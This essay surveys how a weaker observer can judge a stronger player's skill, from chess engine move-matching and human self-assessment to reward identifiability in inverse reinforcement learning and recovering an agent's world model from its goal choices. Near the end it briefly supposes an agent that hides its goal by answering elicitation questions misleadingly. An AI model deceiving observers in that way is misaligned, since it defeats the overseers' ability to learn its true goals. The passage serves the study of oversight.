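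Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, accept Crafty's ranking of the players at the top and bottom but note that the other places changed with search depth. They also suggest that Rybka 3's developers may have tuned it on Fischer's games, which would have made his moves look better. Their own method estimates how strongly a player favours the moves that an engine values highly, a quantity similar to β in the Boltzmann-rational rule. They tested it on groups of players with nearly equal Elo ratings, using about 13,000 to 31,000 positions per group.

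| Elo rating | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 | 2400 | 2500 | 2600 | 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated competence | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.32 |

The estimate rises at every step, so comparing moves tracks a measure of strength that is independent of the engine. It rises by 0.16 over the first 300 rating points and by 0.10 over the last 300, which suggests that the best players are harder to tell apart, although the scale may not be even.

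### The objection that the judge rewards imitation

Riis (2006) objected in *Computer analysis of world champions* that Guid and Bratko had only measured which champion played most like the chess program Crafty. By this measure, Crafty would get a perfect score, and programs much stronger than Crafty might rank below weaker ones. Against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001, Kasparov played a bishop move that Riis calls crushing and perhaps the only way to win. Crafty, searching 12 plies, rated it more than two pawns worse than its top move and did not rank it among its twenty best. Crafty also penalized Fischer 0.41 pawns for a rook capture against Bent Larsen, although no other move won clearly.

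Neither game came from a title match, so neither affected the published scores. Occasional errors of this size also have little effect on an average. Kasparov's average loss per move was 0.028 pawns higher than Capablanca's, so Crafty would have had to undervalue about 14 of every 1,000 Kasparov moves by two pawns each to explain the difference.

Averaging does not answer another of Riis's points. If a position is a draw with perfect play, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, but the best move against a fallible opponent is the one most likely to provoke a mistake. Which move that is depends on the opponent. Riis therefore expects even a very strong engine to underrate an attacker like Mikhail Tal, who made games difficult on purpose.

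In a letter published with Riis's article, Guid and Bratko answered readers who thought the judge had to be stronger than the players. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p and the engine finds it with probability p_c. Each position also has n inferior moves, and anyone who errs is equally likely to choose any of them. If the errors are independent, the player and the engine agree with probability

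p′ = p × p_c + (1 − p) × (1 − p_c) / n

The first term is the probability that both find the best move, and the second is the probability that both make the same mistake. With p_c = 0.7 and n = 10, a player who is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.633, or 63.3 per cent. Players who are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time score 56.6 and 49.9 per cent. All three scores are far below the players' true accuracy, but they rank the players correctly, and the engine does not favour the player of its own strength.

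The formula preserves the order whenever p_c is above 1 / (n + 1), so the engine only has to do better than picking at random. But a weak judge needs more data. With p_c = 0.7, the scores of the two best players are two standard errors apart after about 430 positions each. With p_c = 0.2, that takes about 8,300 positions each.

Riis objects that an engine can misrank players when their errors are not independent of its own. If the engine finds the right move 70 per cent of the time, a perfect player scores only 70 per cent, because every move the engine fails to find counts as the player's mistake. A player who copies the engine, errors included, scores 100 per cent while being right only 70 per cent of the time.

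Something much weaker than copying can upset the order. Many positions contain one tempting wrong move. Suppose that whenever a player and the engine both make a mistake in such a position, they choose that move.

| Player is right | Score if errors are independent | Score if player and engine fall for the same moves |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 90% | 63.3% | 66% |
| 80% | 56.6% | 62% |
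| 70% | 49.9% | 58% |

If every player tends to make the same errors as the engine, the ranking stays the same. But if only the weakest player does, that player scores 58 per cent, above the 56.6 per cent of a player who finds the best move more often. Shared errors therefore need not change the ranking, as long as no player shares many more of them than the others.

The agreement between Crafty, Shredder and the two Rybkas is some evidence that Capablanca's ranking wasn't due to his playing like Crafty. It is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent programs would be, because all four search to a limited depth and may undervalue the same long sacrifices. A much stronger engine is a better check. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how Jean-Marc Alliot ran Stockfish on 640 processors to analyse more than two million positions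 from 26,000 games. The published table includes six of the champions Crafty ranked, but not Capablanca. Both engines put Kramnik first of the six, but Fischer rises from fifth under Crafty to second under Stockfish, and Karpov drops from second to last. The stronger engine may not be the only reason for these changes, because Alliot compared champions in their best years and didn't restrict the games to title matches. The differences are also small, since Karpov would still be expected to score 46 per cent of the points against Kramnik.

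### How well people recognise better reasoning

The psychologist David Dunning and his colleagues gave people a logical reasoning test and then asked them to judge other students' answers. According to Dunning in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, the participants correctly identified a student who got about 4 of 20 questions right. But they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13 right. Offering up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference.

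Guid and Bratko's formula predicts both results if people count an answer as correct when it matches their own. Suppose each question has five possible answers and the judge gets 62.5 per cent of them right. The perfect student then agrees with the judge on 12.5 of the 20 questions. The student with 4 correct answers agrees on 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.375 / 4 = 20 per cent, or 4 questions. Dunning gives the same explanation, that people think a correct answer is wrong because they trust their own. Random error in the estimates is a less likely cause because, although it could only lower the estimate for a perfect score, it should also have raised the estimate for the weakest student.

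Seeing better work doesn't automatically correct this. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment in which people took a grammar test and then saw others' answers. The top quarter raised their estimate of their own rank from the 70th percentile to the 80th. The bottom quarter, who had judged the others' grammar less accurately, did not significantly change theirs.

People can also share errors in the way that worries Riis. In one puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) reports data on 36 people who each used one approach throughout ten such puzzles. The 28 who got every puzzle right thought they had solved 8.9 on average, and the 8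 who got every puzzle wrong thought they had solved 8.3. A judge who always turned over A and 4 would give the 28 correct solvers no marks and give full marks to anyone who made the same mistake. Adding more judges would not help if most of them also made it. Dunning warns organisations that a crowd's opinion can mislead when too few of its members recognise the best idea.

A judge could correct for its own errors if it had an accurate estimate of how often it is right. Suppose an engine that is right 70 per cent of the time gives a player a score of 63.3 per cent. Solving the formula for p shows that the player is right 90 per cent of the time. But if the engine's accuracy is wrongly put at 90 per cent, the same calculation gives 70 per cent for the player, and the stronger of the two looks like the weaker. People seem prone to overestimating their own ability in this way. *Why Do Fools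 Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning, 2026) cites a study in which chess players believed that their ratings understated their ability by up to 180 points on average. Critics attribute much of the pattern in people's self-estimates to statistical noise, and Dunning replies that researchers have established ways to correct for it.

In chess, wins and losses limit such illusions because they can show an observer that another player is better than it is. Comparing that player's moves with the observer's own can never show this, because no player can match the observer's choices better than the observer itself does.

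### Learning to understand a stronger player's moves

Experts can recognise that a player is stronger without understanding how it plays. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) notes that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge only a machine had. AlphaGo won that game, but the win doesn't show how much the move contributed. The move is famous because it was exceptional, so it is a poor guide to how often experts misjudge a stronger player.

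Schut and colleagues studied the problem more systematically with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns associated with particular plans, and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then used each pattern to produce a set of chess puzzles.

Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. They solved puzzles unaided, then saw the lines of play AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

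| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final round, since no comparison group solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

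One puzzle shows what they gained from the lines. The grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The detour pays off much later, when White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that works only because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what was wrong with playing the bishop directly. This player found none of the four AlphaZero moves for this pattern before seeing the lines and two of four afterwards.

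This is encouraging for an observer that plans a little less well than the demonstrator. The grandmasters only had to follow the plan once somebody laid it out, not discover it themselves. But they saw AlphaZero's calculations, which included replies its opponent might have chosen, while an ordinary observer sees only the moves actually played. They were also four of the strongest players in the world, and a beginner shown the same lines might not see why the final position is good for White.

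A player can also choose the same move as a stronger planner without understanding it. In another puzzle, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's pawn move at the first attempt but missed the queen manoeuvre and slow pawn advance meant to follow. In the last round, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on the same pattern, expecting Black to keep an extra pawn or piece. Crafty's method would have given the first answer full credit because it compares only moves, not the reasons for them.

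### From judging skill to inferring a goal

Crafty's ranking and the grandmasters' lessons were both based on the assumption that the player wanted to win. An observer who doesn't know the player's goal can't use such a ranking as it stands, because a player who mainly wanted to capture pieces would often choose different moves from Crafty and be ranked as weak, however good it was at capturing them.

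When the goal is known, the observer can use the ranking to decide how far to trust its own judgement. For example, when the engine that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with a player who is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the player is right in 74 per cent of cases, the engine in 19 per cent, and neither in the rest. If the player is only as strong as the engine, each is right in 42 per cent of disagreements. So the observer can learn that it should usually defer to the stronger player, although it still can't tell which disagreements are the exceptions or why the player's moves are good.

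Inferring a goal is harder than ranking players because the observer's errors add up instead of averaging out. Suppose a strong player makes ten deep sacrifices in 1,000 moves, and the observer wrongly judges each to be two pawns worse than the alternative. In a ranking, this adds 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02 pawns to the player's average loss, about a seventh of a typical champion's average loss. The observer's other errors affect every player, so they largely cancel when it compares players.

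The error does not cancel when the observer compares two goals for the same player. As in the earlier sacrifice example, each sacrifice raises the odds that the player has a taste for them. If β is 1 per pawn and the taste would add two pawns' worth of value to each sacrifice, each one multiplies the odds by 4.2.

Sacrifices that the player refused would count against the taste. Each refusal of one that looked just as bad to the observer would multiply the odds by 0.57, so about 25 refusals would offset the ten sacrifices. A strong player does refuse unsound sacrifices, and a shallow observer can't tell them from sound ones. Whether the observer infers the taste therefore depends on how often sound and unsound sacrifices arise, which has nothing to do with what the player wants.

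## Which further observations make the goal identifiable

The observer may be able to separate the candidate goals by watching the same agent in an environment where its actions have different consequences, or by giving the agent known goals. Observing more of the same behaviour often isn't enough to separate them.

### A second environment

If a person values a gamble that leads to A or B with equal probability at 0, the observer knows only that 0.5a + 0.5b = 0, where a and b are the rewards for A and B. The reward a could be any number, with b = −a. If the odds then change to 60/40 in favor of A and the same person values the gamble at 2, the observer also knows that 0.6a + 0.4b = 2. Only a = 10 and b = −10 satisfy both equations.

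A second environment can also expose potential shaping. For example, two men each divide their time between a town and an island. Every day, each man either stays put or goes to the ferry, which always sails. His reward depends on where he is and what he does. Let γ be 0.9 and β be 1.

| Action | First man's reward | Second man's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the ferry in town | 0 | 9 |
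| Stay on the island | 0 | −1 |
| Go to the ferry on the island | 0 | −10 |

The second column is the first column with a potential of 10 for the island, so both men go to the ferry on half of all days. Storms then begin to cancel some sailings, and both men know how likely a cancellation is.

| How often the ferry sails | First man goes, in either place | Second man goes, in town | Second man goes, on the island |
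|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nine days in ten | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Half the time | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| Never | 50% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The second man gets his bonus of 9 for setting out, whether or not the ferry sails. If the ferry always sails, the penalties for being on the island and leaving it cancel the bonus. When a storm strands him in town, he keeps the bonus and can earn it again the next day. If the ferry never sails, going and staying have the same consequences, so an observer can learn from his choice only how much he enjoys setting out.

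*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this idea for a demonstrator that follows the maximum causal entropy model and whose reward depends only on the state and action. A single policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. Observing policies for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, which never affects behaviour in this setting.

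*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple interpretation of "sufficiently different". Identification fails if shaping a reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward. In the ferry example, staying has the same effect in both environments, so the two potentials would have to match. Going to the ferry has different effects, so the same potential would change the reward by different amounts unless it was equal in town and on the island, in which case it would only add a constant.

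This condition is hard to check directly in a large problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a test on the rank of a matrix, the number of independent equations it contains. With ten states and three actions, two environments give 30 equations. The 20 unknowns are the values of the ten states in each environment. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 19, one less than the number of unknowns. A similar test works for three or more environments.

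An observer can also identify the reward in a single environment by watching two experts who share that reward but have different discount factors, provided the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. The ferry example meets this condition, so watching a patient man and an impatient one would be enough. Under the same condition, one expert is enough if the reward depends only on the state, but the observer must know in advance that the man cares only about where he is, not about whether he sets out.

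### What several environments still leave open

Some rewards remain ambiguous however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any world containing an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its present value and not on what the agent does. Two men who differ only in whether they love sunshine will make the same trips if the weather is the same everywhere and nothing they do can change it. The ambiguity matters if they later get the chance to move somewhere sunnier.

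An observer may not need the exact reward to predict behavior. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts produces the right policy in a particular third environment. If that condition holds, a forecaster could predict how the men would respond to a new timetable without knowing how they feel about sunshine.

These results assume that the observer knows the exact policies, the discount factors and the amount of noise. They also assume that the agent wants the same things in every environment and knows how each environment works. If the second man hasn't heard about the storms, he will go to the ferry on half of all days as before, and an observer who knows about the storms will mistake him for the first man.

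### Choosing where to watch

The second environment can differ enough to identify the goal in theory but still provide very little evidence per observation. When the ferry sails nine days in ten, an observer needs about 1,600 days in town before the difference between 52.5 and 50 per cent reaches two standard errors. When it sails half the time, the observer needs fewer than 30.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or the friction of a table, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The method uses a fixed list of possible dynamics and models the reward as a weighted sum of known features. The aim is to find a reward that gives good policies under all the dynamics on the list.

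The method measures information by how strongly the expert's best policy responds to a small change in the reward weights. If a change makes no difference to the policy, as with potential shaping, demonstrations in that environment contain no information about it. For each candidate environment P, the learner calculates

gain(P) = the largest value, over all changes v, of (information P would give about v) / (information already gathered about v)

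Suppose the learner has gathered 10 units of information about how much an expert dislikes effort, and 0.5 units about how much the expert dislikes falling. A demonstration with a heavier load would add 2 units about effort, which is 0.2 times what the learner already has. A demonstration on a slippery floor would add 1 unit about falling, which is 2 times what the learner already has. The learner asks for the slippery floor because the relative gain is larger.

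How strongly a policy responds depends on the true reward, which is unknown, so the learner uses its current estimate of the reward. To make the first estimate reliable, the learner first cycles through all the dynamics on the list. After that, it always picks the dynamics with the largest gain.

The researchers prove that, with high probability, the worst loss under any dynamics on the list then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the list can reveal, not on how long the list is. Their bound for a learner that keeps cycling through the list grows with the list's length. If only one environment in 100 is informative, such a learner uses 99 per cent of its demonstrations on uninformative ones.

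For dynamics that aren't on the list, there is an extra error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because some parts of the reward matter there but aren't revealed by anything on the list. If the ferry sails every day in all the available environments, choosing among them more cleverly won't tell the two men apart.

The experiments used random worlds with 20 states, five actions, and ten dynamics to choose from. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each learned reward under 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

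| How the learner chose environments | Dynamics all about equally different | Dynamics unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Largest gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier design method by Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Observing the expert in several environments helped most when the environments were all about equally different. Choosing which environments to observe mattered more when some were nearly redundant, and brought no benefit when all the dynamics gave the same information. A program that copied the expert's actions from one environment scored 15.05 and 20.01, better than IRL from one environment, so an inferred reward does not always transfer better than copied actions.

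In another test, the learner chose among 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, in which every goal was walled off. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. Watching the two men when the ferry never sails helps in the same way.

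The warm-up seems longer than necessary, since the version without it did better, but the proof depends on it. All the worlds were small enough to solve exactly, and extending the method to large ones is future work.

### When the observer does not know the dynamics

All these methods take the transition function of each environment as given, but an observer with a weaker world model lacks it. Suppose the observer in the gamble thinks the new odds are 55/45 when they are 60/40. It solves 0.55a + 0.45b = 2 and infers rewards of +20 and −20, twice their true size. If it thinks A has become less likely, with odds of 40/60, it infers −10 and +10 and gets the goal backwards.

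Some errors in the observer's world model can be detected. An observer that hasn't noticed any change in the odds would have to conclude that a + b equals both 0 and 4, so no reward fits. In the case with ten states and three actions, two policies contain 40 numbers, and determining the reward up to a constant uses 29 of them. The other 11 can be used to check the transition function, and a wrong one will usually fail. A single environment doesn't allow this check, because a flexible reward can fit any policy. However, a failed check doesn't show which transition is wrong.

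Rolland and colleagues warn that a rank test on estimated transitions can mislead, because the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, and they derive a separate condition for that case. For example, an observer who samples the same ferry in two summers might estimate that it sails on 90 per cent of days in the first and 88 per cent in the second. The rank test could then indicate two different environments when there is only one.

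Cao and colleagues point out that a demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally will eventually reveal all the transitions, so the observer can learn them just by counting. This helps less with a strong expert, who may take a bad action only once in many thousands of choices.

Watching the demonstrator in more environments can't make up for not knowing how they work, because each one adds 20 numbers from the policy but 270 unknown transition probabilities. A task with a known goal in the same environment adds 20 numbers and no unknowns, so by this count at least 14 such tasks are needed to determine the 270 probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that an observer needs the policy for several goals to determine a transition function, just as IRL needs the optimal policy in several environments to determine a reward fully.

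### Reading a probability from a choice of goals

Their theorem works with one transition at a time. Suppose the ferry sails from town with probability P = 0.7, which the agent knows and the observer doesn't. The observer picks a number k and asks the agent to achieve either of two goals:

- raise its left hand, then go to the ferry in town ten times and have it sail at most k times;
- raise its right hand, then go to the ferry in town ten times and have it sail more than k times.

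The agent can always return to town and try again, but it can't influence the sailings. Its best option is to choose the more likely goal at the start, and the hand it raises shows which goal it chose.

| k | Chance of at most k sailings | Chance of more than k | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

With 10 attempts, the agent switches hands at k = 7. The observer subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The observer can make this estimate from the agent's first action, without seeing the ferry.

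An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. At k = 6, raising the left hand succeeds 35 per cent of the time when 65 per cent was possible, which is 54 per cent of the best. An agent with δ = 0.5 could therefore raise its left hand at k = 6, or it could wait until k = 8. The observer's estimate would then be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75, depending on when the agent switches.

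The proof limits how far the switch can move. At the switching point k, the chance of at least k sailings and the chance of at most k are both at least (1 − δ) / (2 − δ). That is one half for a perfect agent and 0.2 when δ = 0.75. Results far from the average are unlikely, so k can't be far from NP, the average number of sailings in N attempts:

|k − NP| ≤ √( N × P(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate of P. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, and raising the hand uses one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. If P is 0.5, the error at that depth is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and 0.2 for one with δ = 0.75. At depth 201, the bound for the second agent falls to 0.1. An observer can therefore estimate P accurately even from an agent that often fails, if the agent can handle long enough goals.

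Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.02 for a perfect agent. That is twice the probability, so the agent might not know that the event can happen at all. The bound is zero when an outcome is certain or impossible, so a traveller who met the theorem's conditions would reveal that a bridge is closed.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned the world from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and then planned with what they had learned. The algorithm's only input was the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

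| Steps the agent learned from | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, yet the models recovered from the better-trained agents were fairly accurate. Increasing goal depth beyond 50 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own ignorance. The agents planned without mistakes, though, so their choices were easier to interpret than a person's or a trained neural network's would be.

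### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

The theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. A randomising agent must have a failure rate below one half, since otherwise it could toss a coin between the two goals every time and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for such an agent. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, it allows an error of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that doesn't randomise. An observer who sees only actions would also have to repeat each question to estimate how often the agent chooses each hand.

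The extension to agents with limited sight proves less than it seems to, because the goals still refer to the true state and there is no time limit. After raising its hand, the agent can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing the world. Similarly, the observer can't set a goal about a fact it has no name for. If a hospital's database omits blood pressure and the observer has never thought of it, the observer can't discover it by asking about recorded states.

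Cifuentes also makes the questions much simpler. "At most three sailings in ten" covers 176 different sequences of results, and the agent has to be good at goals of this kind. The observer can instead offer a choice between r sailings in a row and s cancellations in a row. With P = 0.7, the probability is 0.343 for three sailings in a row, 0.3 for a single cancellation, and 0.240 for four sailings in a row. A perfect agent therefore prefers three sailings to one cancellation, and one cancellation to four sailings. Those two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72.

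### Agents that are competent only in places

An imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate low on goals of every length. If each step is 1 per cent less reliable than it could be, the chance of completing 69 steps is half the best possible. *World Models in Pieces* proves a general version of this for agents that decide from their current state alone, so it examines which parts of the world an agent knows well.

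Its method tests each transition separately, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. The agent chooses whether to aim for exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts, and its choices imply a range for P. If the true P lies in that range, the method certifies the transition. For certified transitions, the error is roughly proportional to 1/n, plus a term that depends on the failure rate. In one test at depth 100, the error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

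In a maze with 625 cells, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent usually fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it often got stuck going in circles.

Certification requires comparing the agent's choices with the true P, or a very good estimate of it. This suits an engineer who has an accurate simulator and wants to know where to trust an agent. But an observer with the weaker world model would have to know a fact already to confirm that the agent knows it. The same paper proves that without an outside check, someone can always construct a false world in which a poor agent appears competent.

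A weaker observer can still make partial use of the method by testing the agent on parts of the world the observer knows, such as roads it has walked. If the agent answers correctly, the observer has some reason to believe what it says about other roads nearby, though an agent with patchy knowledge could still be wrong about them.

### Learning the world model first and the goal second

The observer can combine the two kinds of observation. It first gives the agent known goals and infers the transition function the agent plans with. It then watches the agent pursue its unknown goal and runs IRL with the agent's transition function instead of the observer's own. It repeats both steps in a second environment to remove the ambiguity from reward shaping. Reddy and colleagues' method consists of the first two steps.

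For the second step, the observer needs the world model the agent believes in, even if that model is wrong. Richens and colleagues' algorithm returns this model if the agent's choices are nearly optimal given its beliefs. The observer can therefore infer the goal without deciding whether its own model or the agent's is correct, and has to decide that only when it uses the goal to act.

The gamble shows how accurate the first step must be. The true odds are 50/50 in one environment and 60/40 in the other, so the difference between the two rewards is 2 divided by the change in probability, or 2 / 0.1 = 20. If each probability could be wrong by 0.05, the observer can't be sure that A became more likely, so it may infer the reverse of the true goal. To estimate the difference in rewards to within about 11 per cent, the observer must know each probability to within 0.005. Even with a perfect agent,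 the general bound guarantees that accuracy only for goals about 20,000 sub-goals deep. But a perfect agent's switching point is never more than one success away from the average, so a depth of 401 is enough for such an agent. Two environments that differ more would make the task much easier.

The procedure also needs an agent that will accept goals from the observer and pursue them as competently as its own. A program that follows instructions might do this for thousands of goals, and a person for perhaps a few dozen. This requirement rules out wild animals and chess champions known only from old games. An observer who has only records must rely on methods such as inverse transition learning, which can use a known goal but don't let the observer choose a more informative one.

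Above all, the agent must use the same world model throughout. If the observer finishes its questions and the traveller then hears that the bridge has reopened, the observer will misread her next trip much as it did at the start. People may also simplify their model when a task is hard, so a model learned from easy tasks may not apply to the behaviour the observer wants to explain. An agent that wanted to hide its goal could switch hands at misleading points. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent is really trying to achieve the goals it receives. Repeating some of the questions after watching the agent pursue the unknown goal would show whether its model had changed in the meantime, but not whether its answers were sincere.

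An observer whose only weakness is shallow planning can give the agent known goals and let it do the planning. The observer could tell a chess program to win in one run and to capture as many pieces as possible in another, and see which instruction produces the sacrifice it couldn't explain. The observer then relies on the agent's actual behaviour under each goal instead of its own action values. This works only for goals the observer can think of and put into words, and it can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same moves in every position the observer tries.
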